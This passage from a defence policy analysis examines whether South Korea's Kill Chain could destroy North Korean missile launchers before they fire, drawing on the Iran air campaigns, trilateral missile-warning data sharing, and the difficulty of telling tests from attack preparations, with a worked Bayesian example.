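Iranian crews typically drive the launcher out of a tunnel to a site levelled in advance and raise the missile there, according to Ynet's *Game-changer partnership*. A solid-fuel missile can then be fired within minutes, while fuelling a liquid-fuel one in the open takes several dozen minutes. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) reports that the whole routine can take as little as ten minutes on a prepared site, close to Selva's "dozen minutes or so" for North Korea. Analysts told the newspaper that the hunt was probably forcing crews to set up on roadsides and in fields, which could add as much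 as 30 minutes.

The extra exposure greatly lengthens the decision window. If detection and identification again take a minute each and a bomb from a nearby aircraft takes two to arrive, the people controlling an armed drone have six minutes to decide at a prepared site and 36 at an improvised one. Both campaigns are good evidence that armed aircraft already overhead can hit a launcher in time. They are much weaker evidence that ballistic missiles fired from South Korea could do so, because drones seem to have done most of the launcher hunting over Iran.

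Israel also struck launchers that had already fired. JNS quoted a military spokesman as saying in June 2025 that control of the air had let Israel "close the loop on launchers that had fired at Israeli territory". Two of CNN's sources said Iranian crews had some success in 2026 at firing and driving off before aircraft could catch them. A nearby drone can reduce the search area to a few square kilometres, compared with the 200 that pilots faced in Iraq, but the crew may still reach a tunnel.

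Trapping launchers underground delays their use. US commanders had few bombs able to break into deep bunkers, so they often sealed the entrances instead. The Soufan Center cites CNN's finding that strikes had hit 77 per cent of the visible tunnel entrances but activity at those sites soon resumed. US intelligence reported that Iran had reopened some sites within hours. Satellite images showed freshly dug entrances near Kangavar, in western Iran, weeks after the strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated*. Jeffay (2026) reported in *Israel ‘shocked’ by speed of Iran’s military recovery* that Iran had cleared 50 of 69 entrances at 18 underground sites by August.

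Kill Chain has to hit a launcher before its first missile leaves, and ideally before the North has fired anything. Neither campaign against Iran offers a clear example of this. Most of the launchers that Israel hit before they could fire were hit during a war already under way, when Israel didn't need to judge whether their crews meant to attack. The opening strikes of the June 2025 campaign did come before Iran had fired, but Israel was attacking launchers that Iran would need for retaliation, not responding to signs that they were about to fire.

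### How Korea differs

Korea's short distances would help the attacker. Tehran is about 1,500 kilometres from Israel, whereas almost all of North Korea lies within 500 kilometres of the DMZ. South Korean aircraft could therefore arrive sooner, stay longer and return more often than Israeli aircraft could over Iran. North Korea is also about a fourteenth the size of Iran. But Israel could concentrate on western and central Iran, from which most Iranian missiles could reach Israel, while North Korean crews can hit Seoul from much of their country.

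The North's mountains and thousands of shelters favour the defender. One Iranian missile base near Yazd runs more than 450 metres into granite, and the US and Israel could not keep 69 entrances closed. Sealing the North's shelters would take many more weapons, and South Korea would first have to know which ones held launchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that US planners held back some of their bunker-busting bombs for a possible war with North Korea or China. But the US used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles and more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the war with Iran, and replacing them will take years.

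Air defences could matter even more, because slow drones can hunt launchers only where they can survive. The failure of Iran's air defences in June 2025 surprised many observers, according to FPRI (2025), and Israel lost no crewed aircraft. But in 2026 Iran shot down several drones and forced fighter pilots to dodge missiles near launch sites, as Ynet's *Iran downs Israeli drones as fighter jets maneuver to evade air defenses* reports. A first strike under Kill Chain would face intact air defences. Stealthy F-35s might get through, but South Korea could not keep ordinary drones overhead without first destroying radars and missile batteries, which would itself start the war.

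North Korea may have fewer launchers than Iran had, but they can fire more missiles at once. The 250 short-range launchers that Kim displayed in 2024 are about half of Iran's implied total in early 2026. Each can carry about four missiles, whereas the BESA Center's figures suggest about one for each Iranian launcher. Destroying a North Korean launcher would therefore prevent more launches than destroying an Iranian one.

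South Korea would also have less control over the timing. Layton (2026), in *Middle power offensive air operations*, stresses that an attacking air force chooses where and when to act, and that Israel had long practice in large preplanned operations. Under Kill Chain, South Korea waits for signs of an attack, so the North largely decides when the hunt begins. The commando attacks inside Iran would be especially hard to copy. According to CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*, such attacks take long preparation and cannot be repeated until the attacker rebuilds the networks behind them.

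### Encouragement or warning

Those who see Iran as encouraging argue that modern sensors and drones achieved what pilots in 1991 could not. Hoffmann credits prewar intelligence on storage bases and the routes out of them, and drones that watched continuously and met little resistance. South Korea and the US can gather the same kind of intelligence in peacetime. Hoffmann also found that Iran's launches in 2026 were smaller, less regular and less coordinated than in 2025. On this view, a hunt can succeed without destroying most launchers. Middle East Forum's *Hunt the Archer, Not the Arrow* calls suppression "a form of victory" even without a confirmed kill. Crews that stay hidden cannot fire large salvos, and interceptors cope better with small ones.

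US officials said that Iran's missile fire had dropped by 86 per cent within days and later by 90 per cent, but some analysts doubt that this proves much. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran remains a stubborn foe after absorbing massive US-Israeli attacks* (2026), Iran kept up about 30 missile and drone strikes a day for three weeks, which made Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, wonder whether it was deliberately saving weapons. Tom Karako of CSIS called the effort to destroy the remaining missiles and mobile launchers "maddeningly difficult". Roblin, in *The Pentagon Learned the Hard Way That Scud Missile Hunting Wasn’t Easy*, accepts that sensors and drones have improved greatly since 1991, but expects many North Korean launchers to survive the opening days of a war.

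The case for optimism about launcher hunts is strong once a war has lasted several days, the attackers control the air and launcher crews are afraid to come out. It is weak for the first salvo, which Kill Chain is supposed to prevent and which might include nuclear weapons. Suppose South Korea destroyed two-thirds of the 250 launchers before any fired, matching what Israel claimed after two weeks of joint bombing. The remaining 83 could still launch about 330 missiles. At the rate implied by the night of 15–16 June 2025, about 190 launchers would survive, and they could launch about 760 missiles.

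## How the United States, Japan and South Korea share missile warnings

When North Korean launchers escape a first strike and fire, the United States, Japan and South Korea rely on warning data that give each missile's launch point, path and probable impact point. The three countries have exchanged these data around the clock since December 2023. Interceptor crews can use them to prepare, civil authorities to send people to shelter, and commanders to target the launcher before it reaches cover. The exchange cannot help prevent the first launch, because the data exist only after the missile has left the launcher.

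### From the heat of a launch to a public alert

Infrared sensors on US satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. The US military had about ten early-warning satellites in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US to step up data sharing on NK missiles* (2023). Space War's *Northrop Grumman, US Army install improved missile early warning system* (2020) reports that a US ground station in South Korea receives data directly from the satellites' sensors, and that the US Army and its contractor had upgraded the station by November 2020. American specialists check that the heat comes from a missile, identify its type, and alert military commands and national leaders, according to U.S. Space Forces Korea, the US space command in South Korea.

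The missile's heat fades when its engine burns out, so radars then have to follow it. South Korea has Green Pine radars on land and SPY-1D radars on its destroyers. Their tracks go to Osan Air Base, about 60 kilometres south of Seoul, where the missile defence operations centre combines them with US satellite data. According to the Asia Business Daily's *On-site Coverage of Air Force Missile Defense Brigade Anti-Aircraft Battery*, the centre then works out the missile's speed, height, direction and likely impact area and sends the result to a battalion control centre, which passes it to the control station of an interceptor battery.

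The battery needs this early notice because its own radar has a short range. The newspaper estimates, from similar radars, that it detects ballistic missiles at about 80 kilometres. A missile with a range of 300 kilometres comes down at about 1.7 kilometres a second, by the idealised formula used earlier for flight times, and covers the last 80 kilometres in 47 seconds. Without warning from Osan, a crew would have less than 47 seconds to detect the missile, decide and fire.

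Osan also houses the Korea Air and Space Operations Center, where South Korean and US officers jointly monitor the airspace and direct aircraft. The center aims to respond to threats in as little as two minutes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Inside South Korea’s secretive air defence hub that aims to scramble jets*. When journalists visited in May 2025, an officer there ordered fighters at another base to take off in a drill. The Asia Business Daily reports that these standby crews respond to unidentified aircraft, so neither their eight-minute limit nor the center's two-minute target measures how fast a missile warning travels.

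Governments have published few of the relevant delays. U.S. Pacific Command (2017) reported that in May 2017 it tracked for six minutes, until it hit the sea, a short-range missile fired from near Wonsan on North Korea's east coast. That August, Japan's J-Alert network, which sends warnings to phones, broadcasters and loudspeakers, alerted people in northern Japan about four minutes after North Korea fired a missile over Hokkaido.

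| Step | Published time |
|---|---|
| Launch to South Korean detection | 30 seconds to 1 minute (Yang) |
| US satellite to allied command posts | No public figure |
| Osan to interceptor battery | Described only as "real time" |
| One turn of the battery's radar | 3 seconds (The Asia Business Daily) |
| Launch to Japanese public alert | About 4 minutes (August 2017) |

The four-minute alert predates the current exchange, which may have shortened the delay. A missile takes about ten minutes to reach Tokyo, so a four-minute delay would leave people there with about six minutes of warning. A missile fired at Seoul from 150 kilometres away would land within three to four minutes, so an alert that took four minutes would probably come too late. Officials can issue alerts faster by checking less, but this makes false alerts more likely.

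### What the curve of the earth hides

A distant missile stays out of a radar's sight until it climbs above the horizon. For a radar at sea level, the lowest visible height is roughly

height = *d*²/(2*R*)

where *d* is the distance to the missile and *R* is the earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. Mountains raise this height, and the slight bending of radar waves in the air lowers it.

Suppose North Korea fires a missile from Wonsan to a point 800 kilometres away in the sea between Korea and Japan. One radar is in central South Korea and another is in northern Japan. The positions are illustrative.

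| | Radar in South Korea | Radar in northern Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to launch point | 300 km | 1,100 km |
| Lowest visible height there | 7 km | 95 km |
| Distance to impact point | 950 km | 400 km |
| Lowest visible height there | 71 km | 13 km |

North Korea fired a missile about this far on 8 May 2025. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025), in *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, estimated that it travelled about 800 kilometres, peaked at about 100 kilometres and may have followed an irregular path. A missile on the standard 45-degree arc would have climbed twice as high. On a smooth path peaking at 100 kilometres, the Japanese radar in the example would miss roughly the first fifth of the flight and the South Korean one roughly the last sixth. Radars would miss more of a lower flight, and no sea-level radar more than about 800 kilometres away can detect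 a missile that stays below 50 kilometres.

Japan therefore gains data on the start of the missile's track, which helps it judge sooner whether the missile is heading towards it, while South Korea gains data on the end. Yang makes the same point about missiles that fly north-east, which land closer to Japan's radars than to South Korea's. Data on the end of the track helps South Korea measure what a new weapon can do, but it would rarely help defend Seoul, because a missile aimed at the capital would come down close to South Korea's own radars and might never rise into Japan's view.

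US satellites probably matter more to Seoul, because they can detect launches that hills or the horizon hide from radar. The Korea Times reported worries that missiles that can pull up or change course could evade South Korea's radars on land and at sea. In November 2023 Washington agreed to give South Korea real-time early-warning satellite data through a separate Shared Early Warning System. The system was still unfinished two years later. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025), the two defence ministers expected it to start delivering warnings by the end of 2025.

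### From the 2014 arrangement to the 2023 exchange

Japan ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 to 1945, and military cooperation between the two countries is still contentious in Seoul. In 2012 the South Korean government called off an intelligence agreement with Japan less than an hour before the signing. Under the Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement of December 2014, Japan and South Korea exchanged secrets through the US instead of directly, and only about North Korea's nuclear and missile threats.

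In November 2016, Japan and South Korea signed the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), which allows them to exchange military secrets directly. It sets out how each must protect the other's information but doesn't oblige either to share anything. It renews automatically every year unless one side gives 90 days' notice to end it.

Seoul gave notice in August 2019 that it would leave GSOMIA. South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for wartime forced labour, and Japan had then restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Seoul called the restrictions retaliation for the ruling, which Tokyo denied. Washington pressed South Korea to stay in the agreement, and Seoul suspended its notice that November, hours before GSOMIA would have expired. President Yoon Suk Yeol fully restored the agreement in March 2023.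 The dispute threatened only the direct channel between Seoul and Tokyo, because warnings could still have passed through Washington under the 2014 arrangement.

The exchange that began in 2023 also runs through the US. US Indo-Pacific Command led the work, according to Defense One's *Missile-defense platform shows warming relations between Japan, S. Korea* (2023). Each ally connects its radars to a platform at the command's headquarters in Hawaii, according to The Japan Times' *Japan, U.S. and South Korea to share missile-warning data from next month* (2023). The shared data consist of the launch site, flight path and impact point, according to Choi's *Explainer-US, Asian allies launch system to track North Korea missiles in real-time*.

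Before that, the US had given such data to each ally separately. The Korea Times (2023) reports that no system linked the two allies directly, and quotes a South Korean defence ministry spokesman who said they shared warnings only on "a partial and temporary basis". Shin Won-sik, then the defence minister, said they had done so only during exercises. He added that the earlier data came mainly from ships, whereas the new exchange also includes land-based radars. Shin promised that warnings would arrive "much faster", but published accounts give no figure for the improvement.

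### What a warning can still do

Shared warning data are most directly useful for interception. They help battery crews know where to look before their own radar can detect the missile, and they help commanders choose which battery should fire. The second most direct use is warning people to take shelter, which works much better in Tokyo than in Seoul.

A strike on the launcher depends on knowing the launch point, which becomes less useful as the launcher drives away. In the earlier example, the crew had driven two kilometres by the time a South Korean missile landed, so the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 13 square kilometres. If relaying the warning takes another minute, the circle grows to about 20 square kilometres. South Korean radars and US satellites will usually detect a launch on North Korean soil before any Japanese radar does, so Japan's data probably add little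 to this kind of strike.

### Intelligence from before a launch

The three governments describe an exchange of information about missiles that have already been launched. The *United States-Japan-Republic of Korea Trilateral Ministerial Joint Press Statement* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, gives its purpose as detecting and assessing missiles "launched by the DPRK" (North Korea) in real time. Images of a launcher leaving its tunnel, or intercepted orders to its crew, go through other, more secret channels.

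The main intelligence-sharing channel runs from Washington to Seoul. South Korea relies heavily on American satellite imagery and signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions), according to an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks. The General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA) lets Seoul and Tokyo share such intelligence with each other, but neither government publishes what it shares.

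Brunson, who favours more sharing among the three countries, told the US Senate that his commands want to get better at finding, tracking and destroying missiles "before they reach their targets". That wording could cover launchers on the ground as well as missiles in flight. If the three countries pooled pre-launch intelligence, Japan would be helping South Korea decide whether to strike first, a much bigger political step than exchanging radar tracks.

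### The dispute of 2026

The United States began limiting the intelligence it shared with South Korea in April 2026. The month before, Unification Minister Chung Dong-young had told parliament that North Korea had a uranium enrichment plant at Kusong. According to IANS's *US intelligence sharing with South Korea nearly back to normal* (2026), the US treated this as a leak of shared intelligence, while Chung said he had used public sources. *US curbed intel sharing over Seoul’s disclosure of North Korean nuke site* (Kim, 2026) reports that South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) later confirmed that his disclosure had triggered the limits.

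Teo (2026), in *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains*, writes that the limits apply to satellite intelligence on the North. The chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged partial restrictions in October but said they had not affected the country's security posture. In June Washington had also asked for the NIS to be excluded from a three-way meeting on North Korean cyber threats.

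South Korean officials disagree about how far the limits went. Kim's *U.S. North Korea Intelligence Sharing Limited to Missiles... Effectively Blocked* (2026) reports that a South Korean military official told the broadcaster SBS that only missile intelligence was still coming. That included signs seen before a launch and the missile's height, range and speed afterwards. A senior government official agreed that the US was providing less but blamed the wars in Ukraine and Iran, which had drawn away American satellites and human sources. The next day, according to Yonhap's *Spy agency denies report US only shares intelligence on NK missiles* (2026), the NIS called the report completely untrue and said that the US was still sharing intelligence in many areas and that the total volume had not fallen.

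The official who complained about the restrictions and the agency that played them down both said that missile intelligence was still arriving, though their accounts conflict on almost everything else. The official had little reason to exaggerate what Seoul was getting, so his mention of pre-launch signs is somewhat credible, although he was unnamed and gave no detail. Kill Chain needs the launcher's location to within metres and frequent updates, as well as a warning that a launch looks likely. Nothing published shows whether the US kept supplying that location data and those updates.

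The dispute has since eased. On 4 December a South Korean foreign ministry official would not yet call cooperation normal but expected it to return to normal "before long" (Ji, *Seoul expect US intelligence sharing to ‘fully normalize’*, 2026). Three days later the presidential office said that restrictions had eased significantly (Reuters, *South Korea says intelligence-sharing restrictions with US have eased, News1 reports*, 2026). One official there said that, as far as he knew, most of them were gone.

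The three-way warning exchange probably ran throughout. SBS reported that Washington cannot suspend it alone because it is part of cooperation among three countries. This is a political argument rather than a technical one, since the data pass through an American headquarters. Senior diplomats also stayed in contact. Yonhap's *S. Korea, US, Japan discuss N. Korea's latest missile launches by phone* (2026) reports that officials from the three countries spoke the day after North Korea fired about ten short-range missiles on 29 October. The public is not always informed as quickly. In June, critics faulted Seoul for disclosing a launch late, and the government replied that it was coordinating closely with Washington, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea closely coordinates with US after belated disclosure* (2026).

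The three governments tested the warning exchange before switching it on and said the tests had verified its "full operational capability". They agreed on a multi-year exercise plan and held the first exercise called Freedom Edge in June 2024. The fourth began near the South Korean island of Jeju on 7 September 2026, with ships, aircraft and cyber drills. IANS's *US, South Korea, Japan kick off 3-way military exercise* (2026) notes that it went ahead on schedule, although a month earlier President Trump had ordered the main US–South Korean exercise cut by half. The South Korean military's announcement gives no results for missile warning. The ten missiles fired in October are a poor substitute for a real North Korean salvo, which could involve hundreds.

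### Objections in Seoul

Some South Koreans fear that shared warnings will lead to a shared missile defence network. Yang, in *South Korea-US-Japan, Countdown to Establishing North Korea Missile Intelligence System*, expected this controversy before the exchange began, and described the United States as a bridge between Seoul and Tokyo that would replace a direct link. So far the three countries share only data, and none has a say over another's interceptors. But the worry is reasonable, because commanders who see the same tracks could divide up targets with little extra equipment.

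Others object to any military cooperation with Japan. Shin Jong-woo, a researcher at the Korea Defense & Security Forum, acknowledged to Reuters in 2023 that sharing has always had opponents in both countries, but asked who would refuse it when Japanese people were having to take shelter from North Korean missiles. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, thought a permanent mechanism would be more likely to survive changes of government. The exchange has outlasted the presidency of Yoon, who made mending ties with Japan a priority. North Korea's state media called the plan "a dangerous military action", but the North was testing ICBMs long before the exchange began.

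The 2026 dispute strengthened a different complaint, that South Korea depends too much on Washington. Lee Sung-yoon of the Sejong Institute, a think tank in Seoul, told The Straits Times that the dependence is "lopsided", but he did not see imminent doom and urged Seoul to regain American trust. If the US cut off its data, South Korea's own radars could still warn of most attacks on its territory. The cutoff would do far more harm to South Korea's ability to find launchers before they fire, and Japan's radars could not make up for that loss.

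## Telling tests and satellite launches from attack preparations

North Korea readies missiles for launch many times a year, but it has never fired a ballistic missile at South Korea. If Seoul struck every loaded launcher it found, it would almost certainly start a war over a test. Kill Chain therefore requires evidence of the crew's intent as well as the launcher's location, and intent is much harder to establish.

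### What a raised missile reveals

Crews prepare a missile for a test the same way they prepare one for an attack. Most ballistic missiles launch vertically and turn towards the target in flight, so observers cannot tell from a raised missile where it will go. The target is stored in the guidance computer, which satellites cannot read.

Until the missiles turned east, a sensor watching North Korea's train launch of September 2021 would have recorded much the same activity as before an attack. Open Nuclear Network's *The First DPRK Missile Launch from a Railmobile Launcher* reproduces the state media account, in which the regiment moved into the central mountains at dawn for a drill meant to judge its readiness "all of a sudden". The regiment fired at a point in the sea 800 kilometres away, a range that covers all of South Korea.

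### The signs analysts use

Analysts therefore look at what surrounds the launcher. The table compares a test of a new weapon, a war drill and an attack. The last column is inferred, because North Korea has never carried out such an attack.

| Sign | Weapon test | War drill | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to shipping | Rare for missiles | Rare | None, or a false one |
| Site | Often a known test site | Often an ordinary firing point | Ordinary firing points |
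| Launchers moving | One or a few | A few to a dozen or more | Probably many |
| Wider dispersal | Little | Some | Extensive, unless surprise matters more |
| Communications | Tracking radar, equipment checks | Heavy traffic | Heavy traffic or radio silence |
| Leaders | Kim often watches | Kim often watches | Probably in shelters |
| Civil defence | None | Possible | Likely, unless surprise matters more |
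| Political setting | Often tense | Often tense | Tense |

Tests, satellite launches and attack preparations all involve a raised missile, a crew in the field and a tense political setting. Kim's presence is one of the better signs of a test, since he is unlikely to stand near a launcher that he expects the US to bomb. American analysts saw North Koreans set up a viewing area for him before the ICBM launch of 28 July 2017, according to The Diplomat's *What the US Knew About North Korea's Second ICBM Launch* (2017). In October 2026 he and his daughter attended launches on the east coast. Zwirko's *North Korea upgraded coastal missile site ahead of recent test launches* (2026) found that the North had built new facilities there beforehand. But some tests go ahead without him, so an empty viewing area is only weak evidence of an attack.

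Radio signals can suggest either a test or an attack. A missile on a test flight sends measurements to engineers on the ground, using equipment that an attacking crew doesn't need. Inquirer News' *N. Korea continues missile development* reports that North Korea often tries out this equipment before an ICBM launch. Ordinary radio traffic between a base and its launchers is less informative. The US located Soviet mobile missiles partly by their radio signals, as Open Nuclear Network notes, but finding a transmitter does not reveal its crew's orders.

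Political tension makes both an attack and a test more likely. The North's launches of 12 October 2026 came four days after Seoul announced its first hypersonic test and three weeks after a mine in the DMZ injured three South Korean soldiers, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea reports test-firing of 'tactical' ballistic missile to improve weapons systems* (2026). Yonhap's *N. Korea fires multiple ballistic missiles after SK's hypersonic weapon test* (2026) reported that South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff saw the launches as an apparent protest. North Korea described its test as regular activity. The timing of a test can also be a coincidence. The 2021 launch from a train came a few hours before South Korea tested a submarine-launched missile, and Open Nuclear Network thinks neither side planned the timing.

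Large-scale dispersal would be more alarming, but North Korea would also scatter its launchers if it feared a strike, and Kill Chain gives it good reason to fear one. A crew hiding a loaded launcher in a forest may be waiting to attack or trying to survive, and may not know which. Sending civilians to shelters is ambiguous for the same reason. A government planning a surprise attack might neither disperse its launchers nor shelter its civilians. Egypt passed off its preparations for the October 1973 attack on Israel as an exercise, and North Korea's frequent launches would give it similar cover.

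### Launches the allies saw coming

On 4 July 2017, US personnel watched Kim Jong-un smoke and walk around the launch pad for 70 minutes before North Korea's first ICBM launch, but the US held its fire. The Independent's *The US had a clear shot at killing Kim Jong-un*, which draws on reporting by The Diplomat's Ankit Panda, adds that a recent engine test had led the US to expect an ICBM. Before the launch on 28 July, the US watched the site for weeks, saw some of the preparations in the last 24 hours, and was highly confident about four hours ahead that a launch was coming. Those missiles used liquid fuel and a separate firing table on a paved pad. The Diplomat warned that North Korea might drop such visible steps once the missile entered service, and the country's newer solid-fuel ICBMs need neither the fuelling nor the table.

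The signs were much less clear that November. In Arab News' *Flurry of activity hints at North Korea missile test* (2017), a South Korean official said that a missile-tracking radar had come on at a North Korean base and that radio traffic had surged. The official could not tell whether the North was preparing for a launch or for its winter exercises, due to start that Friday, and said such signs had been frequent. In Interaksyon's *Japan detects radio signals indicating possible North Korea missile test* (2017), a Japanese official called the signals not unusual and said satellite images showed no fresh activity. South Korea's unification minister said Seoul had to "wait and see", according to Oman Observer's *Flurry of activity hints at N Korea missile test*. Within about a day, North Korea launched a new ICBM, the Hwasong-15.

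In May 2022, South Korea's air force detected signs of a launch a day before North Korea fired three missiles. Yang reports in *Knew Signs of North Korea's Missile Launch a Day Before* that the air force lined up about 30 armed F-15K fighters on a runway, but neither South Korea nor the United States fired until the North had. Each then fired one missile into the sea.

These cases probably make launch monitoring look better than it is, because officials have more reason to publicise the launches they foresaw than the ones they missed. The cases also do not show that anyone could have told a test from an attack by its preparations alone, because the allies could also draw on years of North Korean testing and had no strong reason to expect a war at the time.

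### The six-minute response of November 2017

South Korea practised a rapid response on 15 September 2017, when its army fired two Hyunmoo-2 missiles six minutes after a North Korean missile left Sunan airfield in Pyongyang. One hit a point at sea 250 kilometres away, the same distance as Sunan was from the launch site, and the other fell into the water soon after launch. A defence official said the response was fast because the military had detected signs of the North Korean launch in advance, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea fires 2 missiles against N. Korea's provocation* (2017).

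NK News reported that the response to the Hwasong-15 launch on 29 November also took six minutes and involved all three services. The army fired a Hyunmoo-2, a destroyer fired a Haesung-2 cruise missile and a KF-16 fighter released a Spice-2000 guided bomb. According to The Diplomat's *North Korea’s Latest Missile Test and South Korea’s Response* (2017), the military said that all three hit the target simultaneously, at a distance matching the distance to the North Korean launch site. The chronology in the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) lists the event as joint precision strike training.

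A navy, an army and an air force can hardly arrange such a strike from scratch in six minutes, so the response is strong evidence that South Korea expected a launch soon. It is weaker evidence that South Korea knew the launch site or exact time, because staff could have worked out the distance after detecting the launch, and crews on alert for several days could have fired just as quickly.

The response also came too late to prevent anything. By the flight-time formula, a ballistic missile takes almost four minutes to cover 250 kilometres, so one fired six minutes after a launch lands nearly ten minutes after it. To hit the launcher before it fired, South Korea would have had to shoot at least four minutes before the North did, but a day earlier officials had been unsure whether to expect a launch. The launch was a test, so a preemptive strike that morning would have hit a launcher that was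 not preparing an attack. The Diplomat concluded that Seoul might be able to retaliate quickly but had not shown that it could preempt a strike.

### Satellite launches

Satellite launches leave much more time for judgement. Hernandez, in *Proliferation Pathways to a North Korean Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, describes the Unha, a three-stage liquid-fuelled rocket that North Korea assembled at two fixed sites. The analyst Nick Hansen used only commercial satellite images to detect preparations for the 2006, 2009 and 2012 launches between 10 and 26 days ahead. Hernandez calculated that the two sites together could launch only two rockets every 10 to 26 days, and judged that the Unha would make a poor weapon.

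North Korea launched four more satellite rockets in 2023 and 2024, all from Sohae on the west coast. The launches in May and August 2023 failed, the one in November 2023 put a spy satellite into orbit, and the rocket launched in May 2024 exploded. Before each launch, the North gave Japan a range of dates and the areas where debris might fall. These notices were useful but not exact, as the November 2023 rocket took off more than an hour before the announced period began.

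Missile tests are usually unannounced. On 12 October 2026 the South Korean military detected launches at about 9.20 a.m., and the Japan Coast Guard warned ships at 9.40 but left the spaces for the affected area and period blank.

The UN Security Council bans North Korea's satellite launches as well as its missile tests because both use much of the same technology. Engineers who build a rocket that can reach orbit gain experience with large engines, guidance and stage separation. A missile also needs a warhead that can survive re-entry, which a satellite launch does not test. Hernandez cites the physicist David Wright's finding that the Unha's second stage, which burns slowly at low thrust, suits a satellite launch but would shorten a missile's range by more than 1,000 kilometres. By North Korea's account, the 2024 rocket burned liquid oxygen and petroleum fuel, a poor choice for a mobile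 missile because the oxygen must stay extremely cold.

The missile programme also uses Sohae. State media photographed an ICBM engine test there in March 2026, and *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine* (Zwirko, 2026) found signs of another long-range engine test in November. But a rocket on a pad at Sohae gives the allies no reason to decide within minutes. A countdown there would be more worrying if North Korea used it to distract from launcher movements elsewhere.

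### Nuclear drills and hidden warheads

North Korea also rehearses the attack that Kill Chain is meant to prevent, and such a drill can reproduce nearly everything a sensor would detect before a real attack. NIDS (2018), the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes a March 2017 drill by missile units that North Korean state media said were "tasked to strike" US bases. Since 2022 the North has openly practised nuclear attacks. State media said that in September and October of that year its units rehearsed loading tactical nuclear warheads and fired missiles in simulated strikes on South Korean airfields, ports and command posts. In a March 2023 drill, a missile with a dummy nuclear warhead exploded 800 metres above the sea.

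Drills are also becoming more common. *North Korea's 2026 Missile Testing Surge*, an analysis by the maritime security firm Ambrey, counts at least seven launch events between 3 October and 4 November 2026. North Korea increasingly calls its launches "drills", which Ambrey takes as a sign that the weapons are entering service. Salvos are growing too. By Japan's count, the number of ballistic missiles fired has roughly tripled since 2025, rising faster than the number of launches. South Korea's military stepped up surveillance in response to the 29 October salvo, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea fires around dozen short-range ballistic missiles toward East Sea* (2026). As ordinary units take over launches from engineers, the launches will look more like attacks.

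An observer cannot tell from outside whether a missile is nuclear, because the nose cone hides the warhead and the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional one. In March 2023 North Korea unveiled a small nuclear warhead, and posters behind it showed it fitted to eight types of weapon. The North also arms such missiles with conventional warheads. Ambrey reports that in the autumn of 2026 the North tested cluster-type warheads, which scatter small bombs, on a ballistic missile and a cruise missile.

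Nuclear material emits radiation, but too little to measure from far away. In 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested detectors on a nuclear cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship, and the instruments worked at distances of tens of metres at most. A detector five kilometres away would receive at most one ten-thousandth of the radiation that reaches one at 50 metres, and the air would absorb nearly all of that. Analysts might do better by looking for guards and special vehicles in satellite images of a warhead store, but they would need to know where the store was, and a drill with dummy warheads could look the same.

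### Why the starting estimate matters most

Suppose analysts see a sign that appears before 80 per cent of attacks and 4 per cent of tests, where "test" includes drills and the numbers are illustrative. The sign is 20 times more likely before an attack than before a test. The probability of an attack also depends on how likely one was before analysts saw the sign, which statisticians call the prior or base rate.

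In a quiet year, perhaps one launch preparation in 1,000 is for an attack. Among 1,000 preparations, the sign would then appear before an average of 0.8 attacks and about 40 tests, so the chance that a sighting means an attack is 0.8 divided by 40.8, or about 2 per cent. In a severe crisis, perhaps 100 preparations in 1,000 are for an attack. The sign would then appear before 80 attacks and 36 tests, and the chance rises to 80 divided by 116, or about 69 per cent.

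The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, uses odds:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is before an attack than before a test. Here it is 20. The last column of the table gives the ratio analysts would need to become 90 per cent sure.

| Chance of attack before the evidence | Chance after it (ratio of 20) | Ratio needed for 90% |
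|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | About 9,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | About 890 |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 81 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 9 |

The sensors detect the same thing in every row. The result ranges from 2 to 95 per cent only because people's prior beliefs about North Korea's leaders differ. Those beliefs don't come from the sensors or from software that finds launchers faster.

The North's launch record cannot settle the question either. If 150 launches had passed without an attack, a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases) would put the share of launches that are attacks below 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But nearly all those launches took place in peacetime, so they are weak evidence about a week in which both armies are mobilising.

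The evidence is likely to weaken in a crisis. If a frightened North Korea scatters its launchers whether or not it means to attack, dispersal might be only three times as likely before an attack as at other times. A prior of 1 in 10 would then rise to 25 per cent, instead of the 69 per cent produced by a ratio of 20. Adding more signs may not help much, because a single large drill can produce dispersal, radio traffic and raised missiles all at once, so the later signs may add almost nothing to the first. If the signs were independent, two with a ratio of 20 each would have a combined ratio of 400 and raise the same prior to 98 per cent.

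Even a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear attack would justify a strike only if the harm it prevented in an attack were at least 49 times the harm it caused otherwise, because there would be 49 chances of starting a needless war for each chance of stopping an attack. So large a difference is hard to believe when other launchers would survive to fire back. At 69 per cent, the harm prevented would need to be only about half as large as the harm caused, which makes the argument for striking much stronger. Whether either figure would satisfy the legal test of imminence is a separate question.

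### What notices and hotlines could add

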